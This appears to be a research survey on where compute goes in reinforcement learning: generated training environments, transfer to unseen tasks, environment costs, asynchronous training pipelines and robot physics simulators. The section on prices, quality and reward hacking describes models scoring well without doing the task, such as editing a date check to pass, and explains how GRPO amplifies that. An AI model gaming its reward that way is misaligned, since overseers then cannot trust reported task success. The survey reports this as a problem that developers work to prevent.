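In an early comparison, using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but raised the final pass rate. Other choices, such as how to average the loss, mostly affected how fast the model learned. Once the recipe was complete, however, reversing any single choice, including the number format, barely changed the ceiling and mainly slowed learning.

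Because the study measures compute in GPU-hours, its gains in speed include those from keeping chips busy, which were among the largest.

The study doesn't measure the value of better environments. Each curve describes one model on one fixed set of problems, and the team leaves multi-turn agents to future work. But a developer could use the same method to measure that value. They could train the same model separately on two sets of environments, fit a curve to each using a shared test of unseen tasks, and report the difference in speed separately from the difference in ceiling.

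### Generated environments at a fixed budget

SCALER comes close to such a comparison for reasoning problems. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, turned programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments. Each has a program that generates new versions of the problem at a chosen size, for example with a longer list of numbers, and known solutions supply the right answers. A controller keeps the difficulty d near the limit of what the model can do:

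new d = old d + β × (accuracy − target accuracy).

When β is 1 and the target accuracy is 50 percent, the difficulty rises by 0.25 of a level if the model gets 75 percent right. The system trains on 64 environments at a time and replaces any whose difficulty has stopped rising.

| Training data | 1.7-billion model | 4-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| DeepMath, 103,000 problems | 39.1 | 51.1 |
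| MATH, 7,500 problems | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| SCALER | 40.2 | 54.3 |

The scores are averages over five outside benchmarks after comparable training budgets. SCALER beats the better fixed dataset by 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger one. These gains are modest, and on one of the mathematics benchmarks the larger model did slightly worse with SCALER than with either dataset. More promisingly, SCALER's average kept improving for over 1,000 updates, while the fixed datasets levelled off sooner. Scores also rose as Xu and colleagues increased the number of environments from 8 to 2,739 on a fixed budget, but the larger model gained at most about 2.5 points over that whole range.

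Adding training environments can worsen the performance of agents that work from images. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 visual games and puzzles and kept 30 for testing. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on increasingly large subsets of the rest, with the same total training budget each time. Performance sometimes fell as the number of environments grew. One possible reason is that each environment received fewer samples, so they repeated the test with 256 samples per environment. The success rate on the training environments still peaked at 66.3 percent with 40 environments and fell to 42.1 percent with 160. On unseen environments, it peaked at 36.4 percent with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6 percent with 160.

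The team then selected 30 environments that covered many skills without duplicating one another or pulling the parameters in opposite directions. Training on these gave better results than training on all 170, even when the larger set had 5.7 times as many samples. This ratio is the closest published figure to a multiplier for environments, but it counts samples instead of FLOP and excludes the compute used to select the environments. Selection required 40 rollouts in each of the 200 environments and a strong model to label the skills in them. On unseen single-turn tasks, the selected set led by only 0.5 points, which could be noise.

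Training on large, mixed sets of environments may reduce accuracy less for agents that work with text. When Zhu and colleagues combined six environments, average accuracy was 10.7 percent lower than when they trained on each one separately. With text versions of the same six, it was 1.3 percent lower.

Studies of text-based tool use generally report that adding training environments improves performance, with diminishing gains. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4 percent with no environments to 38.5 percent with 1,978, and the improvement slowed after 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, but the second step also adds fewer environments. Because a larger set can also mean more training, these results don't show how much the environments would add at equal compute.

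Two other comparisons suggest that the choice of tasks can matter more than their number. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compares training on 20,000 synthetic problems in four kinds of environment with training on 25,000 real contest problems. The synthetic set led to better results on mathematics tests outside the training domain, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the variety of environments from that of the problems. In *EnvHarness* (2026), 300 environments aimed at an agent's current weaknesses raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real bug fixes, from 47.67 to 54.79 percent, while 300 ordinary environments raised it to 52.13 percent. The agent improved by saving and retrieving written skills, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

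### Trained tasks and unseen tasks

Reinforcement learning can produce large gains that barely extend beyond the training environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each model in one of five environments: online shopping, answering questions with a search engine, crafting items in a game, household chores, and moving around a grid. They then tested each model on all five.

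| Training | Model size | Gain on trained environments (points) | Gain on unseen environments or benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, one environment | 3 billion | 50.7 | 3.3 |
| Xi and colleagues, one environment | 7 billion | 41.5 | 3.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, all 170 environments | 4 billion | 12.3 | 3.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 30 selected environments | 4 billion | 24.6 | 7.2 |
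| Xu and colleagues, 2,739 environments | 4 billion | – | 18.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, 526 environments | 8 billion | – | 12.1 |

The figures for Xi and colleagues are averages over the five training environments. Those for Zhu and colleagues cover single-turn tasks on the fixed budget. The last two rows include only outside benchmarks and aren't directly comparable with the others. For example, SCALER added 18.3 points, but training on an ordinary mathematics dataset added nearly as much (16.1).

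Xi and colleagues found strong transfer between easy and hard tasks within a single environment. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its success rate on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 percent. Transfer between environments was small and sometimes negative. Training the same model on the grid environment lowered its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3 percent.

Transfer is also weaker on harder tasks. On BFCLv3, Wang and colleagues' model gained 26.7 points on the tasks that needed the fewest tool calls, but only 1.1 on those that needed the most. An average gain on a benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to performance on long tasks, which developers most want agents to do.

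### Prices, quality and reward hacking

Environments made by hand are expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees put most tasks at $200 to $2,000, and rare, complex software tasks at $20,000. A replica of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights raise the price four- or fivefold, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

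Generated environments are far cheaper. Wang and colleagues' pipeline cost about $57 per 100 environments. But when they had two language models inspect a sample of 100, one found bugs in 74 and the other in 83, and the bugs made 12 to 14 percent of tasks impossible to complete. The models in training never solved about a quarter of their tasks, either because the tasks were too hard or because they were broken.

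A cheap task can cost more than it saves if it is faulty, because the compute spent training on it is wasted. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that this compute costs about $2,400 per task. It assumes 500,000 tokens per rollout at $15 per million, or $7.50, with 64 rollouts per group and five uses of the task. On those figures, a faulty $200 task wastes compute worth twelve times its price. Mechanize benefits if developers buy expensive tasks, and its assumed token price may be well above what a large laboratory pays for its own compute.

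The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. In the leap-year example, the model might find the real fix in a later version of the project's code, or edit the date check to give the right answer only for 1900. GRPO makes reward hacking worse on hard tasks. If seven rollouts without a hack fail and one with a hack passes, the one that passes has an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. The interviewees said that making a scoring rule robust takes many rounds of testing and remains a priority even though newer models hack rewards less.

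They also described quality control as the main obstacle to building more environments. Finding experts to write tasks is easier than checking the tasks or making sure the experts don't have a language model write them.

### Will better environments cause a jump?

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) expects better environments to be an important source of AI progress, but not to push it above the existing trend. He thinks the trend already consists of many such advances, and that better environments had probably driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. Some people instead expect a sudden improvement once developers obtain better environments, because they think companies have scaled up the compute for reinforcement learning but wasted much of it on poor tasks.

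One objection is that companies had only just started to take environments seriously, so the benefits were still to come. Greenblatt replies that the extra effort would be diverted from other work that was nearly as useful, so the overall pace would stay about the same. He accepts that progress would speed up if environments were a much better investment than the alternatives, but he sees little public evidence for that. A related objection is that companies have been botching their training runs. Greenblatt answers that they always do to some extent, and that even a fourfold gain in effective compute from fixing the mistakes would be worth only about half a year of progress.

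Vladimir Nesov replied that companies need time to turn a new idea into a leading model. He said Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's early chatbots, and Google took longer, so he expected companies to start doing this kind of reinforcement learning well only in 2026 or 2027. This weakens the claim that the trend up to 2025 already included most of the benefit, though good practice spreading slowly could produce steady progress just as easily as a jump.

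Another commenter, jsd, agrees with Greenblatt that it could make sense to spend about as much on an environment as on the compute for training in it, and cites Mechanize's estimate. Greenblatt still expects companies to spend only about a tenth as much on environments as on the compute, because they can buy more chips much faster than they can organize skilled people to write tasks. If he is right, the supply of good environments will grow gradually, which makes steady progress more likely.

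That constraint would loosen if models could build good environments themselves. In 2025, Greenblatt thought this was perhaps three years away and that the effect would grow gradually as models took over more of the work. By 2026, models could build simple environments with little human help, though with many bugs. Training in these environments brings moderate gains on unseen tasks, and the gains diminish as the number of environments grows, which fits Greenblatt's view better than a sudden jump. However, these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters and mostly cheap, short tasks. The case for a jump depends on large models and expensive, carefully checked environments, and the companies that have both don't publish controlled comparisons.

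## Idle hardware and wasted attempts in reinforcement learning

In a reinforcement-learning run, the model's attempts at tasks take up a much larger share of the machine time than of the arithmetic. Some GPUs spend much of the run waiting for others, and many attempts contribute nothing to the model's learning.

### A queue between two groups of chips

Developers often divide the GPUs into two groups. One group, the generator, runs the current model to write rollouts. The environment then scores them, usually on ordinary processors. The other group, the trainer, uses the scored rollouts to update the model's parameters and then sends the new version to the generator.

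Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, treat this loop as a queue. Finished rollouts join the queue, and the trainer removes them in batches. Rollouts arrive at a rate of

useful rollouts per second = rollouts in progress ÷ seconds per rollout × share kept.

Suppose the generator works on 600 rollouts at a time and each takes ten minutes, so it finishes one per second on average. If the developer discards half of them, the trainer receives one every two seconds. A trainer that could process two per second would be busy a quarter of the time.

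If the generator were faster, the queue would grow instead, and each rollout would be older by the time the trainer reached it. Old rollouts are less useful for training, so developers limit their age. Once the queue is so long that new rollouts would exceed that limit before the trainer reached them, the generator must either pause or produce rollouts that the developer will discard.

Moving GPUs from one group to the other can restore the balance, but only temporarily, because the model's behaviour changes during training. It may learn to reason for longer or use more tools, so each rollout takes more time. Longer rollouts also need more memory, so fewer fit on the generator's chips at once.

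### Training without waiting

In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, the generator produces a whole batch with the current version of the model, and then the trainer updates the model. Each group of chips is idle while the other works. The trainer can't start until the slowest rollout has finished.

This second delay can be large because rollouts vary so much in length. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the average rollout was 14,628 tokens and the limit was about 32,000. If the generator had waited for the longest rollout in each batch, up to 54 percent of its capacity would have gone unused. The Olmo team avoided this with continuous batching, which starts a new rollout as soon as another finishes.

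Asynchronous training lets the generator and the trainer work at the same time. The trainer takes whatever rollouts are ready, updates the model and sends the new parameters to the generator. In some systems, the generator switches to the new parameters partway through its unfinished rollouts, so a rollout might begin with version 40 of the model and end with version 43. In a benchmark for *Olmo 3*, adding these in-flight updates raised the generator's output from 1,358 to 2,949 tokens per second.

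### The cost of learning from old attempts

The disadvantage of asynchronous training is staleness, which means the trainer learns from rollouts that an older version of the model generated. These rollouts show which choices worked for that version, but the current model may have changed. Repeatedly correcting the old version's behaviour can push the current model too far in one direction.

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Training was stable with no delay. When the rollouts came from a version of the model that was 8 updates old, performance collapsed after about 220 updates. With delays of 16 and 32 updates, it collapsed after about 150 and 130 updates, respectively. None of the delayed runs recovered.

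Smaller updates can prevent a collapse, but they may slow learning. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how many updates the trainer made before sending a new version of the model to the generator. Doubling this interval roughly halved the largest stable learning rate. If the model then needs twice as many updates, a system that completes them twice as fast saves no time. Too small a cut in the learning rate only delayed the collapse, so a short test could make an unstable setting look safe.

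Both experiments used GRPO without extra protection against staleness. A common protection is to weight each token during training by its current probability divided by the probability recorded when the generator wrote it. For example, a token whose probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.15 counts half as much. Developers may also discard rollouts for which the two probabilities differ too much.

With such measures, moderate staleness seems to do little harm. Khatri and colleagues found that limits of four and eight updates worked equally well in their large study of reinforcement learning. Their asynchronous method also reached about the same ceiling as one that alternated between generating and training, but with fewer GPU-hours, because the chips spent less time idle.

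*Where Does Staleness Accumulate* (2026) points out that a rollout can become stale both while the generator is writing it and while it waits in the queue. Rejecting rollouts based on both delays kept most of the time saved by asynchronous training and gave higher accuracy than training without staleness control.

### A measured speedup

A fair test of asynchronous training has to compare model quality as well as training time. In *MOLT*, a paper from Nvidia, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model synchronously and asynchronously on 16 GPUs. Synchronous training took 164.77 hours for 12,000 updates, and asynchronous training took 68.55 hours, a speedup of 2.4 times. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was practically the same, at 48.91 percent for synchronous training and 48.80 percent for asynchronous training.

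Running two stages at the same time can at most double the speed, so some of this gain must have another source. The paper also attributes the gain to updates not having to wait for the slowest rollout. The accuracy figures were measured halfway through training, after 6,000 updates, so the test doesn't quite establish that the final models were equally good.

*Olmo 3* compares two complete training runs of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The first took about 15 days on an early version of the team's system. The second used a newer version, which added in-flight updates and a correction for differences in token probabilities, and took 6 days with similar performance. This 2.5-fold speedup is close to Nvidia's, but it includes the effect of other engineering improvements.

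### SemiAnalysis's experiments

Asynchronous training removes only some of the waiting. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis published four experiments that trained large open models to fix software bugs. In all four, the generator was too slow to keep the trainer busy.

| Model and chip | Trainer GPUs | Generator GPUs | Longest sequence (tokens) | Time the trainer waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, H200 | 64 | 192 | 32,000 | 30% |
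| GLM-5, H200 | 128 | 128 | 64,000 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, GB300 | 32, later 48 | 24 | 128,000 | 30–60% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, H200, saving unfinished rollouts | 32 | 64 | 32,000 | 60% |

The first two runs used the same environment, batch size (512 rollouts, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems) and maximum staleness (16 updates).

In the first run, the main difficulty was that Qwen3 reasons at length and some rollouts took much longer than others. The team therefore started more rollouts than it needed, kept the first ones to finish and discarded the rest, along with any that failed. It discarded 60 percent of rollouts in total. Not waiting for the slowest rollouts saves time, but it could also bias training against problems that need long solutions.

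The generator had three times as many chips as the trainer but delivered only 1.95 rollouts per second. The trainer could process 2.75, so it waited 30 percent of the time. Its MFU was 10.5 percent, well below the 30 to 50 percent typical of large pre-training runs. The team deliberately gave up some of the trainer's efficiency to help the generator. For example, it kept part of the trainer's data in the host computers' memory, which slows the trainer but reduces the number of GPUs it needs.

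In the GLM-5 run, the problem was instead that the tasks were too easy. On average, all 16 rollouts succeeded on 55 percent of the problems, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from those problems. The trainer could process rollouts five times as fast as usable ones arrived. As training went on, the number of tool calls also rose from 20 to 51 and responses grew longer, which slowed the generator further.

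More generator chips would have reduced the waiting in the GLM-5 run, but they would have spent much of their time on the same easy problems. Replacing those problems with ones the model sometimes failed could have roughly doubled the supply of useful rollouts with no extra hardware, though the gain would be smaller if the harder problems took longer.

These percentages come from single runs by a team still learning to use the software, so they may not be typical of leading AI companies. But the Olmo team had a similar problem. Its trainer spent 75 percent of its time waiting for data.

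### When sandboxes fail

For coding tasks, each rollout needs at least one sandbox. In the GB300 experiment, SemiAnalysis tried running from 96 to 960 rollouts simultaneously. At 960, some sandboxes took up to an hour to start, and others failed to start. Reducing the number to 96 made the system more reliable but left the generator underused. Later stages of the run used 256 and 360.

The cause was a resource limit on the team's account with Modal, which supplied the sandboxes. After Modal raised the limit, the team confirmed that large numbers of sandboxes could run reliably. The episode shows how an inexpensive service can hold up a cluster of expensive GPUs, but it doesn't show that 960 is too many.

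A sandbox that crashes during a rollout can do more harm than one that never starts. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a file-system error or a crashed container may lead the environment to give a low score even though the model did nothing wrong. If the other seven rollouts in a group of eight succeed, GRPO strongly discourages the model's output in the crashed one. The Solar team therefore removes such rollouts before training.

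In its last experiment, SemiAnalysis saved unfinished rollouts and resumed them later instead of discarding them. This preserves work, but the sandbox has to be kept until the rollout resumes. A newer version of the model then continues from files that an older version left half edited, which the team suspects contributed to the low success rate in that run.

### Where the GPU-hours go

The first Qwen3 run used 256 GPU-hours for every hour of elapsed time. The following estimate divides up those GPU-hours, assuming that discarded rollouts took as much work on average as kept ones.

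| Use | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Generating rollouts that the team discarded | 115 |
| Generating rollouts that the team kept | 77 |
| Trainer waiting | 19 |
| Trainer working | 45 |

By this estimate, discarded rollouts and waiting took up 134 of the 256 GPU-hours, or 52 percent. The useful share was less than the remaining 48 percent, because some of the rollouts the team kept belonged to groups in which every attempt failed.

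In the GLM-5 run, the trainer sat idle for about 95 of every 256 GPU-hours. If easy problems took as much work as the others, the generator used another 70 on problems from which the model learned nothing. Together these make up about 64 percent of the total.

Counting only training FLOP would miss most of this. In the Qwen3 run, the generator started 2.5 rollouts for every one the team kept. Assuming equal lengths, at 2N operations per generated token, it used about 5N operations for each token that reached the trainer. Training on that token took another 6N, or 55 percent of the total arithmetic, but the trainer had only 25 percent of the GPUs. Neither waiting nor sandbox startup time adds to a FLOP count.

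As with synthetic text, generation takes many GPU-hours because it uses only a small part of the chips' peak speed. In the benchmark for *Olmo 3*, the generator's MFU was 1 percent even after all the improvements, although it used 43 percent of the available memory bandwidth.

Better engineering can therefore reduce the machine time a run needs without changing its training FLOP. An early Olmo run took 14 days on 9 machines to go through the training problems once. With continuous batching and in-flight updates, the same amount of training took 7 days on 5 machines. Machine-days fell from 126 to 35, a factor of 3.6, while the training FLOP should have stayed about the same.

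Estimating FLOP from GPU-hours is just as unreliable. Assuming 40 percent MFU for all 256 GPUs in the Qwen3 run would overestimate the trainer's FLOP about 15-fold.

### Speeding up one stage

Faster chips or software may speed up generation without speeding up the rest of the run. When the stages take turns, Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − g) + g ÷ s),

where g is the share of the original time spent on generation and s is the speedup of generation. Suppose generation takes 75 of every 100 hours and becomes three times faster. It now takes 25 hours, while the other work still takes 25. The total falls from 100 hours to 50, so the whole run is only twice as fast. Even if generation took no time at all, the run would be only four times as fast.

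*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that speculative decoding, which the FinePhrase team also used, made generation about twice as fast and the whole training process 1.7 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, generation must have taken about 82 percent of the original training time.

The calculation is different for asynchronous training, because the stages overlap and the time per update depends on the slower one. In a representative run for *Olmo 3*, generating the rollouts for each update took 1,000 seconds and training on them took 125. Making generation three times faster would cut the time per update by the same factor, to 333 seconds. Speeding up generation would stop helping beyond a factor of eight, when both stages would take 125 seconds. Speeding up training alone would leave the time per update at 1,000 seconds.

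## Physics simulators and generated data for robots

Robots can also practise in simulation, but their environments have to reproduce gravity, friction and collisions. A physics simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot on one GPU, which has cut the training time for some skills from days to minutes. Developers report simulator speed in several ways, and the highest figures are the least useful for estimating how soon a real robot will work.

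### How a simulated robot learns to walk

A robot's controller, also called its policy, is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, present free software for training such controllers and use it on several robots, including the four-legged Go1. Fifty times a second, the Go1's controller reads the joint angles, the robot's tilt and speed, and the velocity that an operator requests with a joystick. It then chooses a target angle for each of the 12 joints. A simple rule converts each target into a motor torque:

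torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed.

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the movement. The simulator calculates how the torques, gravity and contact with the ground move the robot over the next fraction of a second, then returns new sensor readings.

A reward function scores each step. Its main term here has the form

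reward = exp(−(requested speed − actual speed)² ÷ σ),

where σ sets how strict the scoring is. If σ is 0.25 and the operator requests 1 metre per second, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second earns 0.85 and one standing still earns 0.02. Other terms penalize slipping feet and wasted energy.

The training algorithm, PPO, resembles GRPO, but it compares each result with a second network's prediction instead of with other attempts at the same task. This second network can use exact quantities from the simulator, such as contact forces, because the real robot runs without it.

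The first stage of the Go1's training takes 100 million steps. At 50 steps per second, a single robot would have to walk for 23 days to complete them. On one A100, the simulator and the learning algorithm together process 417,000 steps per second, so the stage takes about four minutes.

The speed comes from simulating thousands of robots at once on a GPU, which can apply the same operation to thousands of numbers in parallel. Older simulators run on ordinary processors and have to copy their results to the GPU where the network trains. Running the simulation on the GPU too avoids this copying, and PPO can make good use of the large batches of fresh experience it produces. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes Nvidia's current simulator, its predecessor Isaac Gym was the first to train controllers for complex robot tasks entirely on one GPU, in 2021.

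Parallel simulation doesn't reduce the number of steps the controller needs, so the gain is in clock time, not in the compute multiplier. Shorter training is still valuable because reward functions are hard to get right. A robot may earn a high reward by moving in a way nobody wanted, and the designer then has to change the function and train again. Zakka and colleagues argue that this cycle is the main reason to care whether training takes ten minutes or ten hours. Fast training also makes the method easier to teach. In a graduate course at Berkeley, students new to reinforcement learning trained their first walking controllers with *mjlab* (2026), a newer framework of the same kind.

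### Four measures of speed

One of Zakka and colleagues' tasks shows how much the common measures differ. A LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand, has to turn a cube to a series of requested orientations without dropping it.

| Measure | Result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated steps per second, including learning | 76,354 | One A100 |
| Multiple of real time | About 3,800 | One A100 |
| Clock time to train the controller | 35 minutes | One RTX 4090 |
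| Clock time to train the controller | 11 minutes | Eight H100s |
| Success on the real hand | Median of 3.5 rotations in a row | LEAP hand |

Each control step covers a twentieth of a second, so 76,354 steps per second amount to about 3,800 times real time, summed over all the copies. If the A100 run used 8,192 copies, as the timing tests did, each simulated hand moved at about half the speed of a real one.

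Training time depends on how many steps an algorithm needs as well as how many it processes per second. On the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, PPO processed about 719,000 steps per second, while SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, processed 31,000. But PPO runs on these simple tasks usually took 60 million steps, and SAC runs took 5 million. At those rates, a full run takes about 83 seconds with PPO and 162 seconds with SAC, so PPO finishes in about half the time despite processing 23 times as many steps per second.

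Clock time doesn't show how much hardware a run used. The eight H100s finished the cube task three times as fast as the single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, but used 2.6 times as many GPU-hours. Zakka and colleagues used the same training settings for both, so the H100s could probably do better with settings chosen for them.

None of the first three measures predicts the last one. In ten trials, the real hand managed between 1 and 27 rotations before failing, most often because the cube became wedged between the fingers and the palm.

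### Genesis and the 430,000-fold claim

In December 2024, an academic team released a simulator called Genesis and advertised that it ran at 43 million frames per second on one RTX 4090, or 430,000 times real time. The simulated scene contained a Franka, a seven-jointed robot arm common in research laboratories.

The documentation for the current version, Genesis World's *Profiling simulation performance*, shows how the two figures are related. In its sample output, 30,000 copies of a scene each run at 1,433 steps per second, for a total of 43 million steps per second. The documented benchmark for the Franka arm uses steps of 0.01 seconds, so each arm runs at 14.3 times real time. Multiplying by 30,000 copies gives a combined speed of 430,000 times real time.

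This arithmetic is correct, but the scene was unusually easy to simulate. The Genesis developers' later account of the tests confirms that the launch figure came from an arm in a static setting. The arm wasn't handling anything, and no controller was learning. Contact is among the more computationally demanding parts of a simulation, because the program has to find which surfaces touch and calculate the forces that stop them passing through each other. Most of that work is unnecessary for a motionless arm in empty space.

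Stone Tao, a developer of the rival simulator ManiSkill3, retested Genesis soon after its release. When the arm had to grasp an object, Tao found that Genesis ran about 150 times slower than advertised, which works out to roughly 290,000 steps per second. Tao accepted that the original comparisons with other simulators had probably used the same scene for each, but objected that nobody trains a robot to stay still and that simulation speed drops sharply once the robot has to walk or pick something up. Tao also noted that Isaac Gym's developers had tested their simulator on three tasks with many collisions.

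The Genesis team replied with a much longer set of tests and published the scripts. The tests covered arms moving at random, arms in continuous collision, two four-legged robots, and grasps of balls, cubes and more complicated objects, some while shaking. The team disputed the 150-fold figure, but by choosing a wider range of tests it largely accepted Tao's criticism of the original choice. The speed measured in a grasping benchmark also depends on settings such as the length of each step and how precisely the simulator solves the contacts, so two honest tests can give quite different speeds.

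The Genesis project page for version 0.3.0, released in August 2025, still advertised the disputed headline figure of 43 million frames per second. The software has changed considerably. *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026), from Genesis AI, the company that now develops the software, reports that a rebuilt compiler runs manipulation and walking benchmarks up to 4.6 times faster than the compiler the company started from about a year earlier. These benchmarks are much better tests than a static arm.

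### Speeds on useful tasks

*Isaac Lab* and *MuJoCo Playground* both report throughput with learning time included, which makes their figures more useful than a pure simulation speed.

| Task | Simulator | Hardware | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm opens a drawer | Isaac Lab | Eight RTX Pro 6000s | Over 1.6 million |
| Arm with a many-fingered hand lifts an object | Isaac Lab | Eight RTX Pro 6000s | Over 900,000 |
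| Go1 walks on flat ground | MuJoCo Playground | One A100 | 417,000 |
| Go1 walks on rough ground | MuJoCo Playground | One A100 | 291,000 |
| Franka arm opens a cabinet | MuJoCo Playground | One A100 | 136,000 |
| Berkeley Humanoid walks on flat ground | MuJoCo Playground | One A100 | 120,000 |
| Berkeley Humanoid walks on rough ground | MuJoCo Playground | One A100 | 30,000 |

The table isn't enough to rank the two simulators, because the chips, the tasks and possibly the step lengths differ. It does show that the task has a large effect on speed, since the same humanoid on the same chip is four times slower to simulate on rough ground.

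The CPU can also limit simulation speed. In *Isaac Lab*'s drawer test, a workstation with one GeForce 5090 nearly matched a server with two RTX Pro 6000s, mainly because the workstation's CPU was much faster at single-threaded work. Nvidia wants to remove this bottleneck in later versions and in Newton, a newer physics engine that the paper describes as a planned addition.

When a controller works from images, simulation can take up less than half of the training time. Zakka and colleagues trained two such controllers, one for a pole on a cart and one for a Franka arm lifting a block. Physics, rendering and running the controller took only 9 percent of the training time for the pole and 43 percent for the arm. Most of the rest went into updating the neural networks. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast simulator would speed up training by a factor of at most 1.1 for the pole and 1.75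 for the arm.

### Between simulation and reality

A controller that works in simulation may fail on the real robot because the simulator gets some things wrong. Friction, the flexing of cheap parts and delays between a command and the motor's response are hard to model. For controllers that use cameras, the simulated lighting and materials also have to look realistic.

Suppose two fingers hold a 200-gram cube. To stop it slipping, each must press with a force of at least

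force = weight ÷ (2 × friction coefficient).

The cube weighs about 1.96 newtons. If the simulator sets the friction coefficient to 0.8, each finger must press with 1.2 newtons, and a controller rewarded for saving energy might learn to apply 1.5. If the real coefficient is 0.4, each finger needs 2.45 newtons and the robot drops the cube every time. Running the simulator ten times as fast would only make the controller learn the wrong grip sooner.

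The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which the simulator gives each copy of the robot different physical properties so that the controller has to succeed under all of them. With friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.0, the controller would learn to press with at least 3.3 newtons, or to adjust its grip when it senses slipping. Either would work at the real value of 0.4. A fixed grip of 3.3 newtons would still fail if the real coefficient were 0.2, and it might crush something delicate. A wider range is safer but harder to learn, so the controller usually needs more simulated experience. A faster simulator can help with the reality gap by generating that experience in less time.

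Zakka and colleagues measured the LEAP hand's motor properties where they could and randomized other parameters, including friction, the cube's mass and the strength of the motor response. They also added errors to the cube's measured position, because the camera sometimes loses sight of it. In their manipulation experiments, a Franka arm turned a foam block to the right position in 85.7 percent of 35 real trials, after ten minutes of training on 16 A100s. A controller that used camera images to lift a block succeeded in all 12 trials, although its arm could move only within a vertical plane. Twelve trials are also limited evidence, since a robot with a 78 percent success rate would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20.

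### Why real data is still needed

The Go1 learned to walk without any real training data, so a faster simulator can only save time, not reduce the real data needed. To train a robot to handle varied objects in ordinary rooms, a simulator needs realistic objects, scenes and tasks as well as accurate physics. A faster simulator doesn't supply these, so someone still has to build them or collect the data to build them.

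Genesis AI set out to generate training data in simulation, but has found that it can afford to collect real data at the scale it needs for now. It says simulated data still needs significant work to match the conditions a robot will meet. So it trains its models only on real data and uses the simulator to test them. A full evaluation takes under half an hour in simulation but would take more than 200 hours on one robot.

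To check the simulated tests, Genesis AI ran three models on 14 tasks in both simulation and the real world, with 200 attempts per task. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.90, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the simulator can help choose between the company's models, though it comes from the simulator's developer and covers only three models. Getting the results to match this closely also took a year of work on everything from motor timing to rendering. Faster testing could let the company choose better data and training methods, which might eventually reduce the real data it needs, but it hasn't reported such a reduction.

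### Multiplying human demonstrations

Many manipulation robots learn by imitation instead of reward. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, and the model learns to reproduce the movements. These demonstrations are slow to record, so developers use simulators to produce more of them.

*GR00T N1* (2025) describes an Nvidia model with 2.2 billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a humanoid robot. The team recorded a few dozen demonstrations for its pre-training tasks. A program called DexMimicGen cut them into segments, such as reaching for a cup or placing it on a shelf, and adjusted each segment to new object positions. It then joined the segments, replayed them in simulation and kept only the successful attempts. This produced 780,000 trajectories, equivalent to 6,500 hours of demonstrations, in 11 hours.

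The data was generated about 590 times faster than one person working without a break could produce it. But the paper doesn't give the number of machines used during the 11 hours, so the figure measures elapsed time, not compute. It also doesn't account for how useful each hour of data is. Hundreds of variations on one demonstration probably teach a model less than the same number of separate human attempts.

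Nvidia's *Building a Synthetic Motion Generation Pipeline for Humanoid Robot Learning* (2025) repeats these figures and adds that combining the synthetic data with real data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40 percent over real data alone. Real data alone is the right baseline, but the article gives no tasks, trial counts or success rates. A 50 percent success rate with real data, for example, would rise to 70 percent if the gain is relative, or to 90 percent if Nvidia meant percentage points.

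The main real-robot results in *GR00T N1* compare the model with Diffusion Policy, an established imitation-learning method that the team trained from scratch, so they don't isolate the effect of generated data.

| Human demonstrations used | Diffusion Policy | GR00T N1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| All | 46.4% | 76.8% |

These are average success rates, with partial credit for incomplete tasks and usually ten trials per task. With a tenth of the demonstrations, GR00T N1 nearly matched Diffusion Policy trained on all of them. This looks like an almost tenfold saving in real data for a new task, but the comparison can't show how much of the saving came from simulation, because GR00T N1 had already trained on other real robot data, human videos and generated data, and its design differs from Diffusion Policy's.

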